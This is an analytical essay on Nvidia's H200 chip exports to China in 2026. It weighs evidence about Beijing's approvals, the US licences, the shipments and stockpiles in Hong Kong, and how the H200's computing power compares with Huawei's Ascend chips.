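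Even an order is imperfect evidence of Beijing's approval. Huang must have had firmer commitments in mind than the two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly "ordered" by December. When he announced in March that purchase orders had arrived, a source at a Chinese company told Reuters that they did not know whether Beijing had given final approval. Nvidia had told the company that it could now place orders, according to LexisNexis' *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia’s H200 AI chip sales, source says*. If other customers also relied on what Nvidia told them, their orders were not independent evidence of Beijing's decision.

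### Four stages of approval

Beijing published no procedure, but the reports suggest that a Chinese buyer had to pass through four stages:

- In-principle consent allowed a company to prepare an order and discuss quantities with officials.
- Ministry sign-off meant that the industry and commerce ministries had agreed to the purchase.
- Settled conditions told the company what else it had to do, such as how many Chinese chips to buy.
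- A purchase order that customs would honour committed the buyer to pay and let the chips into the country.

The statements from late January fit these stages as follows.

| Stage | Evidence that the firms had reached it | Evidence that they had not |
|---|---|---|
| In-principle consent | Bloomberg, 23 January | None |
| Ministry sign-off | Reuters' sources; The Wall Street Journal; MLex | Huang's rejection of the reports |
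| Settled conditions | MLex, for the domestic-chip quota | Reuters' sources, 28 and 30 January |
| Purchase order that customs would honour | None | Huang; Reuters' fifth source |

The Journal and MLex did not mention the ministries, so their place in the table is an inference. Both reported that companies had permission to buy, whereas Bloomberg had described only consent to prepare orders.

Most of the accounts can be true together. Beijing could have been "still deciding" because the state planning agency, the NDRC, had not yet set the conditions. Nvidia could have had no orders because buyers were waiting for those conditions, and no official word because the ministries would have given their approvals to the buyers. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Moves Closer to NVIDIA H200 Chips as China Reportedly Signals Conditional* reported both the approvals and the lack of orders without treating them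 as contradictory.

Huang's "fake news" remark is the exception, because the report was not fake if the ministries had signed off. But a reader could easily have taken the report to mean that the three firms were now free to buy. Huang may have been denying that stronger claim, since the reason he gave was the lack of formal orders. If he was denying the approval itself, either he or Reuters' sources were wrong.

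On 3 February, in *Did Beijing just approve H200 imports for DeepSeek?* (2026), Trivium China questioned Reuters' report that DeepSeek had also received permission. The obvious reason for doubt is that the conditions had not been finalised. The same doubt applies to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, because Reuters' sources described all four companies as being at the same stage.

On 17 March Reuters reported, citing one person, that Beijing had now licensed many customers, and it described the January decision as "preliminary approval". Its January stories had mentioned the missing conditions but had not called the approval preliminary. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026) quoted Huang that day as saying the outlook had changed in the previous couple of weeks, which would be odd if the three firms had been free to buy since January. Some analysts,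 including MERICS, nevertheless treated the matter as settled. MERICS wrote that Beijing had approved the three companies in January to order some 400,000 chips.

### How much each witness knew

Huang was the only source to give his name, and he was very well placed to know whether Nvidia had orders. A binding order for even a tenth of the 400,000 chips would have been worth about $1 billion at the reported price, so he would almost certainly have known about it. David Peters, who oversees export enforcement at the US Commerce Department, later supported him on sales, telling a congressional committee on 24 February that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

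Huang knew less about decisions inside Chinese ministries, but he had just spent a week meeting customers and officials. A company with permission to buy large numbers of H200s had good reason to tell Nvidia. It would be a little surprising if the three firms had the ministries' agreement and none of them had mentioned it.

He also had reasons to be cautious in public. Officials had chosen not to announce their decision, and confirming it might have annoyed them while the NDRC was still writing the terms. The head of a listed company also risks misleading investors if he confirms a multibillion-dollar sale before any customer has committed to it. These concerns might have led him to play down an unfinished approval, though they do not show that he did. Good news from China would have helped Nvidia, so he had little to gain from a false denial.

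The anonymous sources are harder to assess. Someone at ByteDance or Alibaba who dealt with regulators would have known about a sign-off directly, but might also have wanted it reported, since a public approval is more awkward for the NDRC to weaken. However, the sources volunteered details that made the approval look weaker, which people trying to make the deal look finished would probably have left out.

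China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied the approval when AFP asked about it on 29 January. In March, the embassy in Washington said it was still "not aware of the specifics". These answers are weak evidence either way, because officials had responded similarly to earlier reports about Nvidia, both of permission and of a ban.

The industry and commerce ministries had therefore probably agreed to the purchases by 28 January, but the three firms could not yet import chips under that agreement. The evidence that the ministries agreed is good but not conclusive, because it rests entirely on anonymous accounts that may overlap. The figure of 400,000 chips is less certain, since only Reuters reported it, and it was at most the number the companies would be allowed to order. Any account of Beijing's motives in January has to explain why two ministries agreed to the purchases while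 another agency was still deciding the terms.

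## What reached China by November 2026, and who held the rest back

By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, together about 5% of the 400,000 in Reuters' January report. Some more arrived in the autumn, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping. Until mid-March, Washington and Nvidia caused most of the delay, because Nvidia had no licence or would not accept the terms of one. After that, Beijing caused most of it.

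### February and March: terms, licences and a production halt

The first delay came from the licence for ByteDance, which Nvidia would not accept as drafted. The terms it rejected included a know-your-customer requirement, which Bloomberg reported was meant to keep the chips away from China's military.

The objection is understandable, because a chipmaker can check its own customer but has few ways of seeing who rents that customer's processors, and the January rule made Nvidia accountable to the US government for both. The US government set the terms and Nvidia rejected them, so they share the blame for this delay. The Chinese government had no part in it, unless its officials told ByteDance not to hand over the information.

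The licence Nvidia received in February covered only "small amounts". On 5 March the Financial Times reported that the company had stopped making H200s for China and had moved the TSMC manufacturing capacity to Vera Rubin, its next-generation hardware. Reuters summarised the story but could not verify it. Its summary, *Nvidia Shifts to Next-Gen Vera Rubin Production After H200 Sales Blocked* (Tanna, 2026), attributed the lack of shipments to safeguards in the American process.

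Nvidia had about 700,000 finished H200s in December, more than enough for the January order, so the production halt did not itself keep chips out of China. If the report is right, though, the company expected to sell very little there, and it had a profitable alternative. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume deliveries, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November earnings call.

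Nvidia's expectations improved within two weeks. On 17 March Huang said that the company had licences for many Chinese customers, had received purchase orders from them and was restarting H200 production. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) described this as the first movement in Nvidia's China supply chain for more than a year. The word "restarting" lends some support to the Financial Times story, though Huang may have been referring to Nvidia's earlier decision to wind down most Hopper production to make room for Blackwell.

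By mid-March, Nvidia had licences, orders and stock, so from then on American licensing doesn't explain why customers received no chips, although it could still limit how many each one received.

### Licences for 750,000 chips, and no deliveries

Besides the three firms, the ten or so companies that Washington had cleared by May included the online retailer JD.com and distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Each could buy up to 75,000, The Next Web reported, so the licences allowed a total of:

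10 × 75,000 = 750,000 chips

That was nearly twice the January approval, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. Chinese buyers were holding back because Beijing had told them earlier in the year to pause their orders.

American officials had a motive for blaming Beijing, since they had promised that the sales would bring in money. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had less reason to blame it because her company still needed the goodwill of Chinese regulators, but in May she also pointed to the Chinese side. "We are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country," she said, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Nvidia left H200 sales to China out of its revenue forecast.

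The same story, which came from Bloomberg, put the hold-up down to Beijing's familiar worries about its own chip industry and about cybersecurity.

Washington's rules may have made the security concern worse by requiring American testing of H200 shipments on their way to China. An official who had worried about backdoors in the H20 would have worried more about a chip that Americans had already handled. But the concern cannot have been decisive for every purchase, because from the summer Beijing let in some chips that had presumably gone through this testing.

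### July: a limited scheme and the first shipments

On 8 July, The Information reported that Beijing planned to allow limited purchases. Companies had to state how many chips they needed and why. The total was expected to be under 200,000, but The Straits Times reported that officials had not yet settled it. China's embassy in Washington described the country's position on American chip exports as consistent, which is hard to reconcile with the previous six months.

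Six days later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, confirmed that the first chips had shipped. "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that he called the quantity "trivial". The total included both H200s and equivalent chips, sent to mainland China or Hong Kong.

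Kessler had a reason to play down the number, since members of both parties at the hearing were criticising him for weak export controls and little-used licences are easier to defend. But his department had also given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, so a large understatement would have been risky. Asia Times' report that Nvidia shipped no H200s to China in the first half of the year also supports his account.

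The timing is some of the best evidence about who was responsible for the delay. Nvidia had held licences for many customers since March and had plenty of chips. If Asia Times was right, the first exports came in the first two weeks of July, just as Beijing was telling companies that they could buy. The American position had changed little in the meantime, although Washington was still adding buyers. On the day of the hearing, Reuters reported new approvals for a unit of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and two other companies.

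Kessler gave no dates, so a few early shipments could have left before Beijing changed its guidance. But no other explanation fits the four months between March and July as well.

### August: why the chips went to Hong Kong

On 18 August, the Financial Times reported the deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent and wrote that a few other Chinese companies could soon receive similar batches. It did not name Alibaba as a recipient.

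By then the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, compared with the 75,000 reported in May, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary of the story. Washington may have raised the limit, or the two sets of sources may have described different licences. On the August figure, ByteDance and Tencent had each received a tenth of their US limit.

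Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the remaining chips outside mainland China. The Financial Times attributed this limit to Chinese regulators, who wanted to support domestic chipmakers. The regulators told the companies that they could ship the processors to Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border.

American rules help explain why the destination was Hong Kong and not, say, Malaysia or Singapore. By default, BIS still refused licences for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. But US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence to sell H200s to a Chinese company could cover chips kept there. That made Hong Kong about the only place where both governments would let ByteDance keep the chips.

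It was a poor place to use them. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* added that Hong Kong "can't power them". The scale of the problem is easy to estimate. Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers, and each uses up to 700 watts:

500,000 × 700 watts = 350 megawatts

The chips alone would use the output of a mid-sized power station, and the rest of each server, the network and the cooling would need a good deal more. Hong Kong's grid could perhaps supply the electricity, but the chips also need buildings with enough power and cooling, which take years to plan and build in a small, crowded city.

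For ByteDance, permission to keep another 90,000 chips in Hong Kong was therefore worth far less than permission to bring them to the mainland. If Chinese regulators understood this, their offer was close to a refusal. Or they may have seen Hong Kong as a place to hold chips before admitting them a batch at a time. Reuters' sources later described the stock there as awaiting shipment to the mainland, which fits the second interpretation better.

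The week before, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had told Chinese customers that they could resume orders, Tom's Hardware reported.

### Deliveries after August and the stock in Hong Kong

About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing had let some chips into the mainland in the preceding months but had not approved large-volume imports. One person said "several" major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Other chips had come in small quantities through intermediaries and indirect routes.

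"Several" probably includes the August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. If it means three to five companies, the official total was 30,000 to 50,000 chips, so deliveries continued after August but remained small.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a larger number. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Kress told investors. At the December price of $27,000 this would be:

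$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

At $33,750, the price including the full American tariff, the number would be about 71,000. Both figures are around a fifth of the January approval, well above the 5% that the August deliveries represent, but they include every Chinese buyer, not only the three firms.

The two counts can both be right. If a Chinese company took its chips in Hong Kong, as regulators had suggested in August, the sale would appear in Nvidia's revenue even though nothing had crossed the customs border into the mainland. Nvidia's category could also include H20s or other equipment sold with the chips. The reports of individual deliveries are the better guide to how many H200s are running on the mainland.

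Nvidia, rather than its customers, probably still owned most of the stock in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's sales to China in the quarter.

The figure of 600,000 needs some caution, because the American duty on that many chips would have been:

600,000 × $6,750 ≈ $4 billion

That is a lot to pay before the Chinese government has agreed to let the goods in. Nvidia may have expected approval to follow quickly after July, or the two sources may have overstated the stock. But the number is in line with the 700,000 finished chips Nvidia held in December and the 500,000 reported in August.

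If the 600,000 figure is roughly right, American restrictions were no longer the main obstacle by the autumn. Kessler had described shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong together as trivial in mid-July, so nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived in the following four months, and the United States had let them leave. Under the 50% cap in the January rule, Nvidia would have had to ship at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers first, so the cap must also have been loose enough to allow exports on this scale.

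Weak demand does not explain the stock either. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reported. That is over $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of H200s built to sell for about a quarter of that were just across the border.

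Part of the increase was worldwide. On the November call, Kress said customers were renewing long-term Hopper rentals at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney. Even so, a price that high makes it unlikely that the domestic-chip quota kept the three firms from buying. At a 70:30 ratio by value, the quota would have added about $11,600 of Chinese chips to each H200, which is small compared with the premium on the unofficial market.

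The three firms also kept ordering other Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October that they had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complied with US export rules. The combined list price was over $35 billion, more than three times the value of the January H200 order. These cards may not all be delivered, as happened with the H200, and in September 2025 Beijing had told companies to stop buying a similar card. Still, the orders are further evidence that the companies had money for Nvidia's chips but could not spend it on the H200.

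### November: Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board, effective immediately. Kress became interim chief executive and remained finance chief. Huang had lobbied for the H200 sales for months and was their most prominent supporter at the company.

On the earnings call five days later, Kress told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reported. Nvidia's revenue forecast did not include any sales of these products to China.

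Beijing's import restrictions do not fully explain Nvidia's decision to stop selling these products. Nvidia had just sold $2.4 billion of them in one quarter, and if it were only waiting for import approvals, it could have kept selling whatever the authorities let through. Stopping altogether suggests that something had also changed at Nvidia or in Washington.

There are signs of both. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee that would oversee national security and export controls and strengthen the company's contacts with the US government. The board's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A company trying to repair its standing in Washington might well decide that selling to China was not worth the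 trouble.

Washington had also just extended its licence requirement to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule probably did not cause the halt directly, because H200s going to China already needed a licence. But Chinese companies had been able to rent newer chips abroad than they could import, so the rule gave them more reason to want H200s at home in the same week that Nvidia stopped sending them.

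Nvidia could also afford to stop selling to China. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, of which licensed sales to China made up about 2%, and it forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter without them. Hopper rental prices were rising, so it could probably find other buyers for many of the chips in Hong Kong, although it would need permission to move them and would not get the duty back.

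This does not make Nvidia responsible for the chips that failed to arrive before November. It had built them, obtained licences for them and apparently moved them as far as Hong Kong. But after 17 November, a reversal by the Chinese government would no longer have been enough to bring them in.

### What American terms ruled out

US licences allowed the three firms to import fewer chips than the 400,000 that Beijing reportedly approved in January. The limit was 225,000 in total at 75,000 chips per firm, or 300,000 at 100,000 per firm. Whatever Beijing did, the firms could not import the remaining 100,000 to 175,000 chips unless Washington raised the limits again or they could also buy through licensed distributors.

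| Quantity | Chips | Compared with 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| US limit for the three firms, at 75,000 each | 225,000 | 56% |
| US limit for the three firms, at 100,000 each | 300,000 | 75% |
| Beijing's July scheme, all companies | under 200,000 | under 50% |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | 20,000 | 5% |
| Sold to all Chinese customers, August to October, estimated from revenue | 71,000 to 89,000 | 18% to 22% |
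| Held in Hong Kong in early November | 600,000 | 150% |

Beijing held back most of the rest. If Alibaba also received about 10,000 chips by November, the three firms had about 30,000 on the mainland. Their American licences allowed them another 195,000 to 270,000, and Nvidia had the stock to supply them.

Beijing seems to have objected mainly to the volume of chips, which fits the regulators' reported wish to support domestic chipmakers. The American terms also gave it good reasons for caution, because the know-your-customer requirement exposed information about Chinese companies' clients and the United States could withdraw the licences at any time. Washington could therefore be seen as indirectly responsible for the refusals as well. But Beijing accepted the same terms for the batches of 10,000, even though a client list is no less sensitive when the order is small.

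The risk that Washington might cut off supplies, by contrast, does grow with volume. A company that has trained its models on 10,000 H200s can switch to other chips more easily than one that depends on 100,000. But Beijing could decide how much dependence to accept, and it accepted very little.

These refusals are good evidence of what Beijing wanted between March and November, but weaker evidence of what it wanted in January, when the American licences did not yet exist. If Nvidia had accepted the terms for ByteDance in late January, it could have tried to ship tens of thousands of chips by mid-February, as it had hoped. Customs would then have had to admit or refuse them within weeks of the ministries' agreement. Because Washington and Nvidia were still arguing over the licence, Beijing did not have to make that choice until the spring.

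## How much computing power was at stake, and whether Chinese chips could supply it

The 400,000 H200s in the January approval would have given China nearly half as much computing power as Huawei was expected to produce in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that Huawei's output that year would match about 880,000 H100s, which are older Nvidia chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H200. The 20,000 chips delivered by mid-August came to about 2% of Huawei's expected output.

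How badly China needed the H200 is central to the disagreement about Beijing's motives. The answer depends on the measure, because Huawei's best chip has specifications fairly close to the H200's, but Huawei's total output is tiny compared with Nvidia's.

### Speed, memory and bandwidth

Chipmakers usually describe an AI chip by its arithmetic speed, memory size and memory bandwidth, which is how fast data moves between the memory and the processor. Training depends mostly on arithmetic speed. Answering queries often depends more on bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each piece of an answer. A chip can do arithmetic about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but with less precision.

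| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 192 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 781 | – | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
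| Huawei Ascend 950DT | – | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 |

Nvidia advertises a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H200, twice the figure in the table. The higher figure applies only when half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern, which the chip can skip. Lenovo Press's specifications list both figures, and the lower one is the better guide to ordinary training.

In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a Huawei executive said a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips can perform up to 300,000 trillion operations per second, or about 781 trillion per chip. The H20's figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*, the 910C's memory figure from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and most of the B200's figures from *NVIDIA DC chips comparison*.

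The claim that the H200 has "roughly six times" the H20's performance refers to arithmetic speed:

989 ÷ 148 ≈ 6.7

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reached the same ratio for the H100. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gave a higher figure for the H200, 13 times the H20's speed, but it divided an H200 speed that assumes the chip skips zeros by an H20 speed that does not.

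The H200 has about one and a half times the H20's memory and only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. A company that wanted chips mainly to answer queries therefore got far less than a sixfold improvement from the switch, though the improvement for training was very large.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips are much faster than the H200. The B200 does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 3.54 times the H200's total processing performance, the measure used in the US rule (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

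### What 400,000 H200s could do

If all the chips in the January approval ran at full speed together, they would perform:

400,000 × 989 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second

Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so 40% of full speed is a more realistic assumption. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that gives:

4 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations

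The same calculation for 20,000 chips gives about 6 × 10²⁵.

The largest American data centre in December 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A 90-day training run across the whole site, at the same 40% utilisation, would perform about 8.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The January approval therefore covered nearly one and a half times the computing power of Colossus.

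The Council also found that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, so that comparison will soon be out of date. If the trend continued, a training run that took 8.5 × 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2025 would be followed a year later by one that took about 3.6 × 10²⁷, three times what the 400,000 chips could do in 90 days.

In practice, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have got much less than 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations of training out of the chips. They are competitors and would have kept their chips at separate sites. During training, chips must constantly exchange data, which is much slower over long distances. Split equally, the chips would have given each firm about 133,000, enough to perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly half of what Colossus could do. The firms would also have used many of the chips to answer queries,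 and the chips would have arrived over several months.

A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations from the same chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the think tank Institute for Progress, found that leading laboratories commonly use 8-bit arithmetic. Adjusting for this would raise the totals for both the firms and Colossus, so the comparison between them still holds.

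Even the 20,000 chips that arrived by August could be useful to a single developer. DeepSeek reportedly trained its well-known models on a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. ByteDance's 10,000 H200s were therefore probably enough to train a respectable model, though not one on the scale Colossus allowed.

### Whether Huawei's chips were close to the H200

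Reuters wrote in January that Chinese chips lagged far behind the H200. The same month, Del Sozzo and colleagues called the H200 only "marginally more powerful" than the Ascend 910C. Both statements are defensible because the paper compared the chips' published specifications, while a buyer must also consider how well a chip works and whether it is available.

According to published specifications, the H200 is about 27% faster than the 910C at 16-bit arithmetic and has 10% more memory and 50% more memory bandwidth. "Marginally" fits the first two differences but is a stretch for bandwidth. The Institute for Progress put the lead in arithmetic at about 32%, presumably because it used a slightly lower speed for the 910C.

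The gap was wider in use. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. That makes the H100 about 1.7 times as good as the 910C, and the H200 has more and faster memory than the H100. Nori Chiou estimated in December that an H200 was worth two to three of the best Chinese chips, a somewhat higher ratio.

Software explains part of the difference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on Huawei's 384-chip system, describes moving existing work to Huawei's CANN software as "almost friction-free", but Epoch AI considered CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. At least for large training runs, that failure is better evidence than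 a description of how the software is meant to work.

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its 384-chip system loses under 3% of bandwidth when chips communicate between servers instead of within one, according to the CloudMatrix384 paper. At Huawei's stated speed, each system can do as much arithmetic as about 300 H200s, so matching the H200s approved in January would take roughly 1,300 systems. Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems.

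Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950 series introduced in 2026, do 8-bit arithmetic at about half the H200's speed and have less total processing performance than the older 910C. Industry analysts who called the series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures were probably referring to memory. The 950DT has slightly more memory than the H200 and about 83% of its memory bandwidth, but Huawei did not plan to release it until the last quarter of 2026. The 950PR, available since early 2026, has a third of the H200's bandwidth.

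Huawei claimed that a card built on its new 950PR chip was 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Such comparisons can make the new chips look better than they are. The claim is for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 does not support directly, so nobody can verify it with a like-for-like test.

Epoch AI attributes the step backwards to Huawei shrinking the new chip's processors to make them easier to manufacture. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, which Huawei had reached through a shell company despite US export controls. For the 950, Huawei depended much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with older equipment. A teardown also found Korean memory in the 910C. The 910C, which came closest to the H200, was therefore partly foreign-made, and its specifications overstate what Chinese factories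 could supply without help.

### How many chips Chinese factories could make

Epoch AI's central estimate was that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips were also much faster, Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gave a lower figure, under 1%. It counted only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compared them with the output of all the company's American competitors. The two estimates are compatible, and Epoch AI's is the better measure of Huawei's total supply.

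Memory was the main bottleneck. AI training chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and sits beside the processor. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the controls took effect. Epoch AI expected that stock to run out in 2026, when CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, was only starting to make HBM in quantity.

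The shortage limited which chips Huawei could make. Half of the 1.5 million were 950PRs, which probably use slower memory that is easier to get in China. Huawei designed that chip for recommendation systems and for the first stage of answering a query, when the model reads the user's text. The other half had faster memory and were better suited to training:

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Equivalent in H200 arithmetic |
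|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Huawei's chips suited to training are therefore equivalent to about 500,000 H200s, and those with Chinese HBM account for only about 120,000 of that total. The H200s approved in January would have supplied 80% as much training power as all of Huawei's suitable chips, and more than three times as much as those with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI called its smuggling estimates highly speculative, so the split could be wrong. If much less was smuggled, China would need the H200 more.

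This strongly supports the view that China was short of chips for training. The shortage was less severe for answering queries, since Chinese chipmakers could produce the 950PR in large numbers.

### Chinese chips' growing share of the market

Chinese companies were nevertheless buying many more domestic chips. The market-research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia's AI chip shipments in China fell 44% year on year to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), which cited a Reuters report. Nvidia had 34% of the market, Huawei 28%, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

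These shares imply a total market of about 2 million chips, of which Cambricon supplied about 100,000. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Cambricon had hoped to sell 300,000 in 2026, so it would have needed to sell twice as many in the second half as in the first. If Epoch AI's estimate for the year was right, Huawei also had to speed up, from 572,000 chips in the first six months to more than 900,000 in the next six.

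IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips is puzzling because Nvidia reportedly shipped no H200s to China in those months. IDC did not specify which products it had counted or whether they included Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell there. The count could include weaker graphics cards, H20s already in the supply chain, or smuggled chips. It is also hard to reconcile with Bernstein's forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to around 8% in 2026, unless Bernstein was measuring sales by value or expected a collapse later in the year.

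Counting chips also overstates how much computing power the weaker ones supply. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had passed half of the market by July, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. A month earlier, Deng (2026) had written in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two Chinese companies were set to dominate AI servers. Both reports can be true if companies bought domestic chips mainly to answer queries rather than to train advanced models.

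China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributed Nvidia's decline to both governments' policies, so the market shares do not show how many companies would have chosen Huawei if they could have bought H200s freely.

### Nvidia chips rented abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them. US export controls let them rent chips in other countries' data centres over the internet, the Council on Foreign Relations noted in December 2025, although they could not own the same chips. Renting even gave them access to Blackwell. By total processing performance, about 113,000 rented B300s would match the 400,000 H200s:

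400,000 ÷ 3.54 ≈ 113,000

Offshore sites large enough to be useful existed or were on the way. The United States planned to sell 35,000 Blackwell systems to the United Arab Emirates alone in 2025, and the Council calculated that these would have half the processing power of Huawei's output for the year. A single foreign buyer could therefore assemble a large amount of computing power, though Chinese companies would not necessarily be able to rent it. It is much less clear how much ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent rented.

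Renting chips abroad suits training better than serving Chinese users. Engineers can train a model on chips thousands of kilometres away, but users notice the delay when answers come from that far, and a company may not want to send users' data abroad. If the three firms could train overseas and use Huawei's chips to answer queries at home, refusing H200s would do less harm than the shortage of Chinese training chips suggests.

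This option was available in January, when Beijing reportedly approved the purchases, but it became less reliable as Washington tightened its rules in May and November. The H200 therefore became more valuable to the three firms while Beijing was keeping most of the chips out.

### Whether the sales would narrow the American lead

People in Washington argued about how much China would gain. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called Trump's decision to allow the sales "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at the National Security Council, said it was "possibly decisive in the AI race" because China already had plenty of engineers and electricity and mainly lacked chips.

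The Institute for Progress estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales could cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The institute also calculated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build training systems as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money, a cost the Chinese government could partly subsidise.

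Those estimates are for unlimited sales, and the effect depends heavily on the number of chips. A rough version of the comparison, with Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's output (equal to 23 million H100s) and Huawei's (880,000), gives these results:

| H200s added to China's supply in 2026 | Nvidia's output compared with China's supply |
|---|---|
| None | 26 times |
| 20,000 | 26 times |
| 400,000 | 18 times |
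| 3 million | 6 times |

The calculation leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, rented chips and smuggling, and it counts Nvidia's whole output as American although the company sells to many countries. It still shows that the January approval would have narrowed the lead noticeably without threatening it. The more alarming forecasts assumed far more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, for example, considered exports of 3 million H200s in 2026, more than seven times the number approved in January.

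The administration defended the sales by saying that the United States would keep its best chips for itself. It reportedly planned to sell China chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Wang and Delach called this approach "strategic obsolescence". Critics replied that an older American chip could still be better than anything China makes. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips as of December 2025.

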